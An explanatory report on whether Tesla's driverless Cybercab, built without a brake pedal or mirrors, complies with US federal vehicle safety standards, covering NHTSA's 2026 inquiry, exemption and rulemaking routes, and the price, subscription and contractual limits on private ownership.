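
The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, and how well a car protects people in a crash. NHTSA had not yet proposed a standard for how well an automated driving system must drive, according to a June briefing from the law firm Sidley, *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The legal question about the Cybercab is therefore whether Tesla may sell a car without a brake pedal or mirrors under rules that NHTSA wrote for human drivers.

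### Self-certification and recalls

In the United States, a carmaker certifies that its own car meets every applicable standard, whereas in the European Union a government authority must approve a new model before the maker can sell it. NHTSA oversees the US process and investigates when a certified car appears not to comply. As Stan (2026) points out in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, Tesla followed the normal procedure when it certified the Cybercab itself. The word "applicable" leaves room for dispute because the maker must first decide which standards apply.

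The certificate has legal force because federal law bars anyone from manufacturing for sale, selling, offering for sale or putting into commerce a new car that fails to meet the standards in force when the maker built it. The ban is broad enough to cover a taxi fleet that a maker keeps for itself. It also covers offers, so if the Cybercab does not comply, Tesla would already have broken the law by opening orders in November, before any buyer had a car.

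The law separately bans false certificates. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) quotes the provision, which applies to anyone who, using reasonable care, has "reason to know" that a certificate is false or misleading in an important way. A maker that took reasonable care but misread a standard might not violate this provision, though its cars would still be non-compliant.

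NHTSA can test cars and demand documents. If it concludes that a car does not comply, it gives the maker a chance to respond and can then order a recall, which the maker may fight in court. In a recall, the maker must notify owners and, free of charge, repair the car, replace it with an identical or reasonably equivalent one, or refund the price less a reasonable allowance for depreciation. The maker chooses among these, but if it chooses repair and cannot fix the car properly within a reasonable time, it must replace the car or refund the money. A maker can also ask NHTSA to excuse it from a recall by arguing that the failure is "inconsequential" to safety.

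Many of these recalls cause owners little trouble. In a 2025 recall, for example, NHTSA reported that some Teslas' front parking lights were brighter than the lighting standard allows. Tesla fixed them with a free over-the-air software update, which would not work for a missing brake pedal.

### Brakes, mirrors, lights and wipers

The brake standard is the hardest one for Tesla to meet. *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*, as in force in August 2026 in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), applies to passenger cars built since September 2000 and makes no exception for driverless ones. It requires the service brakes, which slow a moving car, to be "activated by means of a foot control." The parking brake needs a separate hand or foot control, and a warning light must be "in clear view of the driver". NHTSA also designed the stopping test around a pedal, measuring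 the distance from the point where someone applies force to the brake control.

A maker could argue that these clauses govern how a human driver works the brakes and so do not apply to a car that no human drives. The argument is plausible for a warning light that a driver is supposed to see, but much weaker for the foot control, because that sentence does not mention a driver. Google raised a similar question in November 2015, when it asked NHTSA how the standards would apply to a car it was planning without a steering wheel or pedals. In February 2016, NHTSA agreed that the driving system could count as the "driver" for several purposes, but it would not waive the foot control through interpretation and told Google that it would need a rule change or an exemption.

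Standard No. 111 requires each passenger car to have a mirror inside and another outside on the driver's side, and it specifies how much of the road behind the car the driver must be able to see. Federal regulations define the driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control, and a Cybercab has nobody in that position. Tesla could argue that the field-of-view test, and with it the mirror requirement, cannot apply. But the requirement to have the mirrors covers each passenger car, whoever or whatever drives it. In 2014, Tesla and a carmakers' association asked NHTSA to let cameras replace mirrors, which suggests that Tesla did not think cameras already satisfied the rule. That request concerned cars with human drivers, though, so it does not settle how the rule applies to a car without one.

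A driverless car can have the same lamps as any other car, so the difficulty with lighting is the controls. Standard No. 108 requires the turn signals on a car of the Cybercab's width to switch off when the steering wheel turns back, and a person must also be able to cancel them by hand. The driver must be able to switch between high and low beams with a simple movement of a hand or foot. Software can signal a turn, cancel the signal and switch the headlights to low beam, and other people on the road would see no difference. Tesla can reasonably argue that a rule about steering wheel rotation makes sense only in a car with a steering wheel, but it still has to explain why the Cybercab needs no manual control for canceling the signal.

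Two more standards, Nos. 103 and 104, require every car to have a windshield defrosting and defogging system and power wipers with at least two speeds. The wipers must clear set percentages of three zones of the windshield, which NHTSA locates from the position of a driver's eyes. A maker could argue that a car without a driver's seat has no such position to measure from. This is probably the easiest of the four problems to solve, because a maker can fit wipers and a defroster without giving anyone a way to drive the car. Clear glass is also useful in a Cybercab because Tesla's system depends on cameras.

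The other missing controls matter less for compliance. According to *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement* (Cannon, 2026), NHTSA confirmed to a trade magazine that no federal standard requires an accelerator pedal. The standards also don't separately require a steering wheel, although the lighting standard refers to one.

### What NHTSA changed in 2022

NHTSA has already solved part of the problem for cars like the Cybercab. In 2022, it amended 13 standards on crash protection, Sidley notes. Many of the old requirements depended on where the driver's seat and steering wheel were, which left it unclear how to protect someone in the front left seat of a car with neither. The amended standards require the same protection for that person as for a front passenger in any other car. They also exempt cars without steering controls from the rules that limit injuries from a steering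 column.

The 2022 rule also introduced the legal term "manually operated driving controls", which NHTSA has used in its later proposals. It means controls within an occupant's reach, whether or not anyone is using them, that let the occupant steer the car or control its speed continuously in real time.

Before the launch, Tesla said publicly that the Cybercab needed no exemption. Tesla North's *Tesla Found a Way to Mass Produce Its Robotaxi* (2026) reported in April that Tesla had engineered the car to meet "updated" standards that take account of purpose-built driverless designs. The 2022 changes to the standards help Tesla with seats and airbags. But they kept the requirement for a foot control in the brake standard, and as of April NHTSA had not proposed removing it, so the updates cannot explain how a car without a brake pedal complies.

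### The audit query and Tesla's confidential answers

The inquiry that NHTSA opened on September 3, 2026, is an audit query (AQ26002), which examines how a manufacturer met its legal duties and is not a finding that it broke a rule. NHTSA listed "Public Information" as the prompt and estimated that the inquiry covered 1,000 cars. That is far more than the 45 Cybercabs registered in Texas at the launch. NHTSA did not explain the estimate in the notice, but it may include cars that Tesla had yet to put into service.

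NHTSA wanted Tesla's process and technical data, and also wanted to know how much the company had relied on deciding that some standards were "inapplicable to the Cybercab". Tesla's shares fell about 6 percent the next day. Stan attributed the drop to the inquiry and a poorly received update on the Cybercab.

A week later, on September 10, NHTSA sent Tesla a special order, which is a legal demand for information. Lambert reported that Tesla faced penalties of up to $139 million if it did not answer fully and truthfully. A responsible officer also had to swear that the answers were complete and accurate. NHTSA had sent Tesla such an order in 2021, after learning that the company might be discouraging early users of Full Self-Driving from sharing what they knew about its performance.

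The new order contained 21 requests. Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* describes several of them:

- Requests 5 to 7 ask whether a person can drive the car with temporarily attached controls, and whether Tesla relied on such controls to certify it. If Tesla did, it must say which standards depended on them and why removing them was legal.
- Request 9 asks for any evidence that the car fails a standard, even if Tesla considered the test or analysis invalid.
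- Request 19 quotes the foot-control sentence and asks how the Cybercab satisfies it. NHTSA adds that a maker cannot certify compliance with that clause without a foot-operated service brake.

In request 10, NHTSA also asked Tesla to justify each decision that a requirement did not apply. Lambert says these justifications are likely to be the center of Tesla's defense.

The questions about temporary controls suggest another possible defense. Tesla could have certified the car with a steering wheel and pedals attached, then removed them. Some test Cybercabs did have a wheel and pedals, and NHTSA's notice says only that the car lacks "permanently attached" ones. But federal law bars a manufacturer from knowingly making inoperative any equipment it installed to meet a standard. If removing a pedal counts as making it inoperative, Tesla would have broken that law. As Carscoops notes, the order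 does not establish that Tesla did any of this.

Tesla originally had until September 30 to answer. It asked for eight more weeks, until November 25, but NHTSA extended the deadline only to October 30. Tesla responded, and on November 6 Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, reported that the public version of its response was one sentence long: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information."

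NHTSA's staff can still read the full response. Federal rules let companies claim confidentiality for commercial information, but NHTSA decides whether each claim is justified, so it could release parts of the file. Unless it does, outsiders can only infer Tesla's legal argument from the agency's questions and the company's earlier remarks. Test data and drawings might well help competitors, but a list of the standards Tesla considers inapplicable seems less likely to be a trade secret.

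Tesla went ahead with its sales plans during the inquiry. EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026) reported a week before the deadline that Tesla still aimed to deliver the first cars to customers by the end of the year. Tesla invited its first private buyers on November 13, two weeks after the deadline, while the inquiry was still open.

### The exemption that Zoox obtained

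Tesla could have asked for an exemption, which is federal permission to sell a limited number of vehicles that do not meet some of the standards. The main procedure is called Part 555. Exemptions cover at most 2,500 vehicles a year for each maker, according to Tesla North. Tesla says its Cybercab line can build more than 125,000 cars a year at full capacity, and at that rate it would reach the limit in about a week.

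An applicant for an exemption must show one of four things: that compliance would cause it substantial economic hardship, that the exemption would help it develop or test a new safety feature, that the exemption would help it develop or test a low-emission vehicle, or that the vehicle as a whole is at least as safe as one that complies. Tesla cannot use the hardship ground, which is limited to companies that make no more than 10,000 vehicles a year. NHTSA must also find that the exemption is in the public interest.

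Exemptions on these other grounds last up to two years, and a maker can apply to renew them. NHTSA can attach conditions. When it exempted Nuro's driverless delivery vehicles in 2020, it required reports on how they operated and outreach to the communities where they would run. A company that owns its fleet can easily supply such reports, but one that has sold its cars to private owners could find that harder unless it keeps a data connection to every car.

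Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, first tried the approach that Tesla is taking now. In 2022, it certified that its robotaxi, which has no manual controls, met the existing rules. NHTSA investigated, and the two disagreed for about two years before Zoox agreed to seek an exemption, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). In the petition that NHTSA (2026) published for comment in March, Zoox asked for relief from requirements in eight standards. NHTSA granted an exemption in July for what Stan calls limited commercial deployment, and Zoox could then start charging passengers.

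The exemption process had been notoriously slow. Wccftech's *Tesla Shares Rise By 4% After NHTSA Letter* quotes a letter in which NHTSA said the procedure was "designed for traditional vehicles" and poorly suited to driverless ones. The agency streamlined the process in 2025, and Zoox was the first company to receive an exemption under the streamlined version. General Motors had already ended work on the Origin, its own vehicle without manual controls, and gave regulatory uncertainty as one reason, CBT News reports.

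In January 2025, NHTSA also proposed AV STEP, a voluntary program in which companies would report and disclose more about their driverless vehicles in return for possible exemptions. Industry groups objected to the reporting burden. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on June 26, 2026, because it expected few companies to take part, according to the law firm Crowell's summary, *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

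### The eight rulemakings and the cap in Congress

NHTSA is trying to remove the problem by changing the standards. When it announced the Tesla inquiry on September 4, it said it had begun work on eight rulemakings over the previous year and hoped to finish them "in the coming months". A rulemaking normally starts with a published proposal and a period for public comment. The agency then writes a final rule, and the old standard remains in force until that rule takes effect.

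The proposals keep the existing requirements for cars with manually operated driving controls and make exceptions for cars without them. For these cars, NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles*, for example, would drop the requirement for a display that shows the driver which gear the car is in. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 103 and FMVSS No. 104* (2026) proposes a similar change for wipers and defrosters, and National Law Review's *NHTSA’s Commitment to a Federal AV Standard* (2026) describes another for tire information. The table lists the rulemakings that are relevant to cars without manual controls and whose subjects NHTSA or the law firms identified.

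| Standard | Change for cars without manual controls | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| No. 102, gear selection | No gear display | Proposed in March 2026 |
| Nos. 103 and 104, defrosting and wipers | Exceptions from requirements meant for a driver | Proposed in March 2026 |
| No. 110, tire information | Exception for the tire placard | Proposed in April 2026 |
| No. 135, brakes | No pedal or hand-operated parking brake | Proposed in June 2026 |
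| No. 108, lighting | Not yet published in June 2026 | Work announced by September 2026 |
| No. 111, mirrors | Not yet published in June 2026 | Work announced by September 2026 |

The brake proposal of June 26 matters most to Tesla. A driverless car would need no brake pedal, but its on-board systems would have to operate the brakes, so a maker could not rely entirely on commands from outside the car. The required stopping distances would stay the same. NHTSA would measure them from the moment the driving system sends the electronic command to brake, which the agency considers equivalent to a foot pressing the pedal. The brake warning would have to be visible from every seat. The parking brake would still have to hold the car for five minutes on a 20 percent slope, and a mechanical device would have to keep it engaged.

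NHTSA gave a safety reason for removing the pedal, which is that a passenger might press it by accident or as a prank and interfere with the driving system. But Sidley notes that the agency took no position on how a passenger should be able to tell a driverless car to stop. The new standard also would not test whether the software brakes at the right moment. For now, NHTSA plans to deal with such questions through its separate power to order recalls for safety defects, which it can use even when a car meets every standard.

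The comment period was due to end on July 27, but NHTSA extended it by 30 days at a law firm's request. The agency then had about a week to consider the last comments before Tesla began its Cybercab service.

In its summary of the brake proposal, NHTSA said that automated cars with manual driving controls would have to meet all the existing requirements. The Cybercab would therefore still need a brake pedal under the new rule if the on-screen joystick that passengers found in September counts as a manually operated driving control. Tesla could answer that the joystick doesn't work for ordinary passengers, since the legal definition depends on whether an occupant can use the controls. NHTSA would then have to decide whether a control that only Tesla can unlock counts as one that an occupant can use.

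Congress could also raise the cap on exemptions, which was still 2,500 vehicles a year in September 2026, according to Axios. In 2017, the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have raised the cap in steps to 100,000, but the bill never became law. A 2026 House draft with the same name proposed 90,000, which is still below the stated capacity of Tesla's production line. In June, Congress was still considering legislation on driverless vehicles, according to Sidley.

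### The arguments for and against Tesla's reading

Tesla can argue that a safety standard should be read in light of its purpose. NHTSA calls stopping distance the "primary safety purpose" of the brake standard. A Cybercab that stops in a short enough distance serves that purpose without a pedal, and a pedal within a passenger's reach might make it less safe. Mirrors and a gear display are also useless to a computer. On this view, the standards assume a human driver, and a requirement that exists only for that driver's benefit doesn't apply when there isn't one.

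NHTSA's work gives this argument some support. The agency commissioned a study of how 81 standards apply to new vehicle designs, particularly automated ones, and it acknowledges that manufacturers may struggle to show that such vehicles conform. Axios reports that Lars Moravy, Tesla's engineering chief, told investors on a call that the company had been "open and honest" with NHTSA about the Cybercab for years, and said, "I feel like we have a partner there." Good relations with NHTSA would not amount to legal approval, however, and the agency opened its inquiry within weeks of the call.

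The critics' best evidence is the wording of the brake standard, which requires a foot control in every passenger car it covers. NHTSA has now told Tesla that nobody can certify that a car without one complies with that clause. The agency's proposal also counts against Tesla. In June, NHTSA described it as a measure to "eliminate the mandate for manual brake pedals" in cars that only an automated system will drive. If the mandate did not already apply to those cars, NHTSA would have nothing to eliminate. Tesla could reply that the agency is only clarifying a rule that never applied to them, but that is hard to reconcile with NHTSA's 2016 answer to Google or its requirement that Zoox get an exemption.

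Tesla's approach may also be unfair to Zoox, which stopped relying on self-certification, applied for an exemption and accepted a limit of 2,500 vehicles a year. If Tesla can avoid needing an exemption by declaring the rules inapplicable, it can build as many cars as it likes without any conditions that NHTSA would have attached. Axios calls Tesla's approach a "game of chicken", since the company is betting that its interpretation will survive or that the rules will change before the disagreement has consequences.

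On the public evidence, the critics have the better legal case on brakes. Tesla's position is more reasonable on turn signals and on requirements that depend on what a driver can see. But a car has to meet every applicable standard, so the lack of a foot-operated brake control could by itself make the Cybercab non-compliant. Tesla's confidential response may contain a better answer, such as an unfamiliar way of satisfying the foot-control requirement, and NHTSA has not announced a finding.

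### What the outcome would mean for an owner

If NHTSA accepts Tesla's certification, a private owner would not have to do anything. The car would have been legal from the start, and Tesla could continue to sell it without a federal limit. Other makers could use the same reasoning. The ordinary federal rules on safety defects would still protect the owner, including against defects found in the driving software.

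A long delay is also possible, as the Zoox case suggests. An open inquiry does not stop owners from using the car or Tesla from selling more, but doubt about the car's legal status might lower its resale value. Federal law would not stop an owner from reselling it, because the ban on selling non-compliant cars generally stops applying once someone has bought the car in good faith for their own use.

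New rules would help the cars Tesla has yet to build more clearly than those it has already sold. A car must meet the standards in force on the day it is built, so a brake rule that takes effect in 2027 would not automatically make a Cybercab built in 2026 compliant. Tesla could then ask NHTSA to treat the missing pedal as inconsequential and excuse the company from a recall. The request would have a good chance, because NHTSA would find it hard to insist on a part it had just decided such cars do not need. If NHTSA granted the request, owners would keep their cars unchanged.

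Tesla might instead apply for an exemption, as Zoox did. That would limit later sales to 2,500 cars a year unless Congress raised the cap, and NHTSA could set conditions that affect how owners use the cars. An exemption would not by itself cover cars Tesla had already sold as fully compliant. NHTSA and Tesla would have to deal with those separately, perhaps through a recall or a finding that the failure to comply was inconsequential.

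A finding of non-compliance followed by a recall would be the most disruptive result for owners. Tesla would have to pay for a repair, a replacement or a refund, and none of these suits the Cybercab well. Repair could mean installing a working brake pedal and mirrors in a car designed without them. An identical replacement would have the same fault, while a Model 3 would comply but would need a human driver. Tesla might therefore prefer a refund. If it deducted an illustrative 20 percent for depreciation, the buyer of a $29,990 car would get back $23,992. The recall law refers to the purchase price, so it gives owners no clear right to recover subscription fees.

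A recall alone does not make it illegal under federal law for an owner to keep using the car, and in most recalls the owner can ignore the notice. A Cybercab owner would have less choice because the car depends on Tesla's software and service, and Tesla could keep it parked until the company chose a remedy.

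## The price, the subscription and the first deliveries

On October 21, 2026, nine days before its answers to NHTSA were due, Tesla set a target for delivering Cybercabs to private buyers. Moravy told investors that day that Tesla was "trying to get to customers by the end of this year", though Hogan reported that every Cybercab coming off the Texas line was still going into the company's own fleet. Musk then lowered expectations by saying Tesla would keep the "vast majority" of the cars and sell rides in them. According to Potter's *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*, Tesla described the first deliveries as "small" and wanted to use them to study how ownership, delivery and fleet management work once cars leave its direct control. Hogan described the first customers as more or less beta testers.

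Tesla had approached businesses before individuals. On September 3, it put up a web page headed "Help us build our Robotaxi network", with a form for people who wanted to buy a fleet of Cybercabs or build places to service them, Axios reported. The form only registered interest, and a Tesla representative would follow up, according to Teslarati. The November offer was the first chance to order a car, and it was for personal use only.

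### The November 13 invitation

Tesla announced the offer on its Robotaxi account on X and emailed selected people. It has not disclosed how it chose them or how many Cybercabs it will sell rather than keep for its own fleet, according to TechSpot's *Tesla is selling the Cybercab to private buyers* (2026). Tesla warned in the email that "Initial availability is limited." Nobody outside the company can judge demand without knowing how many people were invited, because selling out in December could mean that a dozen people bought cars or that thousands did.

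Levin noted in *Tesla Opens Cybercab Orders To 'Select Customers' At $29,990* that the price, $29,990 before taxes, made the Cybercab Tesla's cheapest vehicle ever. Buyers also had to pay a nonrefundable $1,000 deposit to hold a place in the December delivery window, though Tesla did not guarantee the date. Klender (2026) reported in *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries* that the order page showed deliveries in Austin.

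On those terms, the buyer carries most of the risk of a delay. A buyer who gives up waiting loses $1,000, even if Tesla's unfinished software or its dispute with NHTSA caused the delay. The sum is small compared with the price of the car, and invited customers are probably keen enough to accept it, but it is unusual to ask this of people who are helping Tesla test whether private ownership works.

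### What the $299 subscription covers

A privately owned Cybercab may not operate without Tesla's Autonomy Subscription, which costs $299 a month. The car's price includes the first month. *Tesla's Cybercab* (Muller, 2026), which draws on the sales agreements, reports that the plan covers the driving software, the data connection, roadside assistance and routine maintenance, including tires and windshield replacements. It also covers remote support, according to *Tesla Puts Cybercab Ownership Behind a $299 Monthly Subscription* (EconoTimes, 2026). Owners pay for registration, parking, charging and cleaning, and must buy their own insurance.

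The $299 monthly fee covers upkeep as well as software. If tires and maintenance cost 5 cents a mile, a plausible figure for a small electric car, someone who travels 12,000 miles a year gets about $50 of upkeep a month. The other $249 or so pays for the driving software, the connection and the support staff.

A Cybercab owner who cancels the subscription, or whose account Tesla suspends, cannot use the car on public roads. Tesla can suspend the driving features if the owner breaks the agreement, according to Potter. On Tesla's other cars, Full Self-Driving costs $99 a month, and an owner who cancels it can still drive by hand. The Cybercab plan also covers roadside assistance, so an owner who lets it lapse would presumably have to pay for a flatbed truck to take the car anywhere.

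Tesla can raise the fee with 30 days' notice, and it treats continued use of the service as agreement to any changed terms. It does not refund the rest of the month when an owner cancels or Tesla cuts off access. Streaming video services have similar terms, but a Cybercab owner who cancels is left with a $29,990 vehicle that does not move. This gives Tesla considerable pricing power over existing owners, limited mainly by the harm a steep increase would do to later sales.

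### Musk's figure of $115

Within a day of the announcement, Musk called the fee too high in a reply on X to the reviewer Brownlee, according to 新浪汽车's *299美元月费约1%车价：马斯克回应Cybercab自动驾驶订阅费太高* (2026). He said the fee should match what owners of other Teslas pay for Full Self-Driving and connectivity, about $115 a month.

According to Schock (2026), in *Cybercab: Musk hält 299-Dollar-Abo selbst für zu teuer*, those two plans cost $99 and $9.99. Together that is $108.99, so a price of $115 would leave about $6 a month for tires, windshields, maintenance, towing and remote support. Tesla would therefore have to subsidize the plan or drop some of what it now covers. That total might also rise, since Musk had previously talked of raising the price of Full Self-Driving once it works without supervision in customers' cars, as Schock notes.

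Tesla had not acted on the remark by early December. The order page still listed $299 on November 15, according to EconoTimes, and news coverage of the annual shareholder meeting on December 3 gave the same figure. Musk was saying what he thinks the price ought to be, but buyers have agreed to pay $299.

### Where a private Cybercab can go

Press accounts differ on where a buyer can use the car. Klender (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab ownership will come with plenty of strings attached*, describes the first buyers as "a select few in the Austin area". Potter lists Austin, Dallas, Houston, Fort Worth and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida.

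The accounts differ mostly because they describe different things. *Tesla Opens Orders for Cybercab* (Herger, 2026) lists the eight cities as the places where Tesla runs its driverless ride service, and says private cars will at first be available primarily in Austin. Kothari reported that even after the Dallas launch on November 19, the service used Cybercabs only in Dallas and Austin, and Model Ys in the other cities.

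The owner's contract does not promise that the car will work in eight cities. Tesla's email said only that it would work in "supported service areas". According to EconoTimes's summary of the agreement, a private car may drive in the areas that Tesla enables for Robotaxi operations, but Tesla may change those areas, and the map for personal use may differ from the map for the ride service. A private Cybercab therefore may not go to a certain street in Houston even if a passenger's app shows that a robotaxi will.

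An owner who takes delivery in December can, it seems, count on using the car in parts of Austin. Dallas is likely to follow, if it is not open to private cars from the start, because Tesla already runs Cybercabs there. Tesla could allow private cars fairly easily in the other six cities, including all three in Florida, because its software already drives Model Ys there. Musk has said that sales will go nationwide once regulators approve, but he gave no timetable.

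Even if Tesla allows a car to operate in several cities, it can't drive between them unless the zones connect. Austin and Dallas are almost 200 miles apart, and Tesla's service covers only parts of each, so an owner would need a truck to move the car from one to the other. Potter also cites early coverage suggesting that the operating zones may be smaller than Tesla's marketing maps imply, which matters most to people who live or work near the edge of a zone.

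### The cost over ten years

The car comes with one month of the subscription, so an owner who keeps it for ten years makes 119 payments. At $299 a month, the payments total $35,581, or $65,571 with the price of the car. After about eight and a half years, the owner will have paid Tesla more for the subscription than for the car. At Musk's preferred fee of $115 a month, the payments total $13,685, or $43,675 with the car, which is $21,896 less.

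Both totals assume that Tesla credits the deposit toward the price and never changes the fee. A constant fee is doubtful, given the terms. If Tesla raised the $299 monthly fee by 5 percent each year, the owner would pay about $9,250 more over the decade.

The cost per mile depends heavily on how much the car drives, because nearly all of the cost is fixed. The table uses two annual mileages. The lower, 6,000 miles or about 16 a day, might suit someone who makes short trips within one city, while 12,000 miles is closer to ordinary American driving. Electricity costs about 3 cents a mile at an assumed 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. This is based on a 48-kilowatt-hour battery and a range of about 295 miles, which imply 0.16 kilowatt-hours per mile, or about 0.18 after charging losses. Insurance costs more and is much harder to estimate, because it is unclear which insurers will cover a privately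 owned car of this kind. The table assumes $2,000 a year.

Tesla's Model 3 is the natural comparison because it is a small electric car that a person can drive anywhere. Its figures assume a price of $37,000, the same insurance cost as the Cybercab, 4 cents a mile for electricity, and 5 cents a mile for tires and maintenance, which the Cybercab's plan includes. One version adds supervised Full Self-Driving at $99 a month. For both cars, the table leaves out taxes, registration, parking and interest, and assumes the car is worth nothing after ten years.

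| Cost per mile over ten years | 6,000 miles a year | 12,000 miles a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercab at $299 a month, price and subscription only | $1.09 | $0.55 |
| Cybercab at $115 a month, price and subscription only | $0.73 | $0.36 |
| Cybercab at $299 a month, with electricity and insurance | $1.46 | $0.74 |
| Cybercab at $115 a month, with electricity and insurance | $1.09 | $0.56 |
| Model 3, driven by its owner, all running costs | $1.04 | $0.57 |
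| Model 3 with supervised Full Self-Driving, all running costs | $1.24 | $0.66 |

Whether the Cybercab is a cheap car depends on the fee. At the current fee, it costs more per mile than a Model 3 with or without the supervised software, although its list price is about $7,000 lower than the Model 3's assumed price. If the fee were $115, it would cost about as much per mile as a Model 3 without the software, and clearly less than one with it.

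TechSpot's simpler comparison puts five years of a Cybercab at about $47,600, more than the price of a new Model 3 or Model Y. That is correct but a little unfair to the Cybercab, because the total includes five years of driving software, tires and maintenance, and the other cars' prices don't. The zero resale value in the table favors the Cybercab. A ten-year-old Model 3 should still sell, while a ten-year-old Cybercab is worth something only if Tesla still supports it and lets the owner sell it.

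These figures do not include the value of the owner's time. At 12,000 miles, the Cybercab at $299 costs 17 cents a mile more than a Model 3, which the owner would have to drive. Someone who commutes for an hour a day might happily pay that to work or sleep on the way. The Model 3 is not an alternative for someone who cannot drive.

That person's main alternative is to hail a Cybercab. The Austin trip priced in September, at $7.77 by Cybercab and $12.10 by Model Y, gives a rough basis for comparison. Owning a Cybercab for ten years, with a fee of $299 a month and 6,000 miles of driving a year, costs about $87,400 including electricity and insurance. The same money would pay for roughly three rides a day at $7.77, or two at $12.10. A person who rides to work and back five days a week and takes four other trips averages two rides a day, so owning would cost them about the same as hailing at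 the higher fare and more at the lower one. If the fee fell to $115 a month, the break-even point at $7.77 would drop to a little over two rides a day.

One trip is weak evidence of what fares will be over ten years, and Tesla may have set its launch prices low to attract riders. Owners also avoid the waits that passengers reported on busy weekends, but they cannot yet offset the cost by using the car to carry paying passengers. For now, buying makes financial sense mainly for people who would otherwise hail a car several times a day, or who expect Tesla to lower the fee.

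### "A few" sales in December

Musk gave a smaller and more concrete forecast at Tesla's annual shareholder meeting on December 3. He said Tesla would sell "a few" Cybercabs that month and broaden sales sometime in 2027, according to Levin's *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*. This fits the small pilot that Tesla described in October.

He also said the car was not ready for private owners because Tesla had not finished the software that would let an individual use a Cybercab and "not have it get stuck somewhere and be unable to rescue it". He expected it in "a week or two", or between about December 10 and 17. When he said this, Tesla had been taking non-refundable deposits for almost three weeks.

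Rescues still depend on Tesla's remote staff, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026), which may be workable for a company fleet. TechSpot cites a Robotaxi Tracker count of 278 Cybercabs in operation in mid-November, about 40 percent of Tesla's robotaxis. Those cars use streets and depots that Tesla chose. Private cars will also end up in home garages, apartment parking decks and narrow driveways, some of which have poor phone reception that would make remote driving slow or impossible.

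Musk did not explain how an owner would rescue the car. The on-screen joystick is an obvious candidate, but if owners could use it, the Cybercab would probably still need a brake pedal under NHTSA's proposed rule. Tesla could more easily defend a tool that lets the owner pick a direction or approve a path while the car controls its own steering and speed.

No delivery to a private buyer was publicly known as of December 4. Musk still spoke of sales in the future tense at the shareholder meeting, and Brownlee was still waiting for his car. If the rescue software arrives on Musk's schedule, Tesla will have two to three weeks to deliver the first cars and meet the target Moravy gave in October.

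## What an owner may and may not do with the car

A private buyer accepts two sets of terms, one for the purchase and one for the Autonomy Subscription. The news site Axios obtained the initial sales agreements, and Muller gives the clearest account of their rules on resale and lending. *Elon Musk sprzedaje Cybercaba, a właściwie* (2026), in the Polish technology magazine iMagazine, goes through the terms Tesla has published. By both accounts, the buyer owns and insures the car but needs Tesla's consent to sell it or earn money with it.

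### Selling, lending and earning money

An owner may not sell or transfer a Cybercab without Tesla's permission. According to Muller, anyone who does owes a contractual penalty of at least $50,000, which is $20,010 more than the car's price when new, and Tesla can disable the car remotely. iMagazine reports that Tesla also has a right of first refusal, so it can buy the car before anyone else does. Neither account mentions a date when the restriction ends.

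Owners generally may lend the car only if they ride along, though Tesla can authorize exceptions through its app. The Cybercab has two seats, so an owner who rides along can take only one other person. Lending a Cybercab carries no risk that the borrower will drive it badly, which is the usual worry about lending a car.

Owners also need authorization to use the car on Tesla's Robotaxi network or any other ride-hailing, delivery or rental platform, according to EconoTimes. Some press reports call this a ban, and for now it amounts to one. TechSpot reports that Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, has suggested Tesla might let customers' cars join the network in the second quarter of 2027.

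### Suspension, repairs, data and disputes

An owner who misses a payment can lose the use of the car. Tesla may also suspend the subscription if the owner wraps the body in colored film, tints the windows or changes the wheels outside an authorized workshop, according to iMagazine. Radar Digital's *Tesla Cybercab costs US$ 29,990 and requires a monthly subscription* (2026) reports that owners must also meet maintenance requirements. Some of these rules are sensible for a car that depends on cameras, because film or tint could cover a lens, but it is harder to see how changing the color of the doors would be dangerous.

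The agreement does give owners a limited way to move the car themselves. iMagazine describes an emergency mode on the touchscreen for repositioning the car on a driveway at up to about 2 miles an hour. It requires a valid US driver's license and an active subscription. People who cannot drive have the most to gain from a Cybercab, but many have no license and would need someone else's help to use this mode. The mode could also hurt Tesla under NHTSA's proposed brake rule, because the company will find it harder to argue that occupants cannot use the on-screen controls if its own contract lets owners use them.

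It is less clear what data Tesla collects from a private car. Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* describes default collection of exterior camera analytics, cabin camera analytics and sound detection data. Tesla presents these as temporary practices for early-access riders, so they may not apply to owners. But to enforce the lending rule, Tesla needs to know whether the owner is in the car, most likely from the owner's phone or the cabin camera.

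An owner who thinks Tesla has disabled a car unfairly will probably have to argue the case before a private arbitrator. Chemello (2026) reports in *Tesla's Safety Lawsuits Never Reach Courts Because Of The Fine Print* that all new Tesla sales contracts contain an arbitration clause. Buyers can opt out by sending a letter within 30 days of signing, though few know this. Sending the letter costs a Cybercab buyer almost nothing and preserves the option of going to court.

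Tesla's subscription terms for supervised Full Self-Driving also limit what a customer can recover in a dispute to one monthly payment. If the Cybercab agreement has the same cap and a tribunal upholds it, the owner of a disabled $29,990 car could recover at most $299.

### The terms in everyday use

By default, the lending rule forbids a parent to send the car to fetch a teenager from practice, because the parent would not be on board, but Tesla could allow it through the app. Muller lists this among the unanswered questions about the car. Tesla might well apply its ride service's age limits and parental consent rule to private cars. A parent who rides along can bring home only one child at a time, so fetching two would take two trips.

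The car will not drive outside the service area. Muller includes road trips among the freedoms that the agreements restrict or make subject to Tesla's approval. Even if Tesla approved a trip, it would also have to enable the roads. A household that visits relatives outside the service area a few times a year could rent a car, but one that leaves the area every week would need a second car.

Tesla can redraw the map, so an owner can also end up outside the zone without moving. The car could then no longer drive home, and the owner would need Tesla's consent to sell it. None of the published accounts mentions compensation for an owner who loses access.

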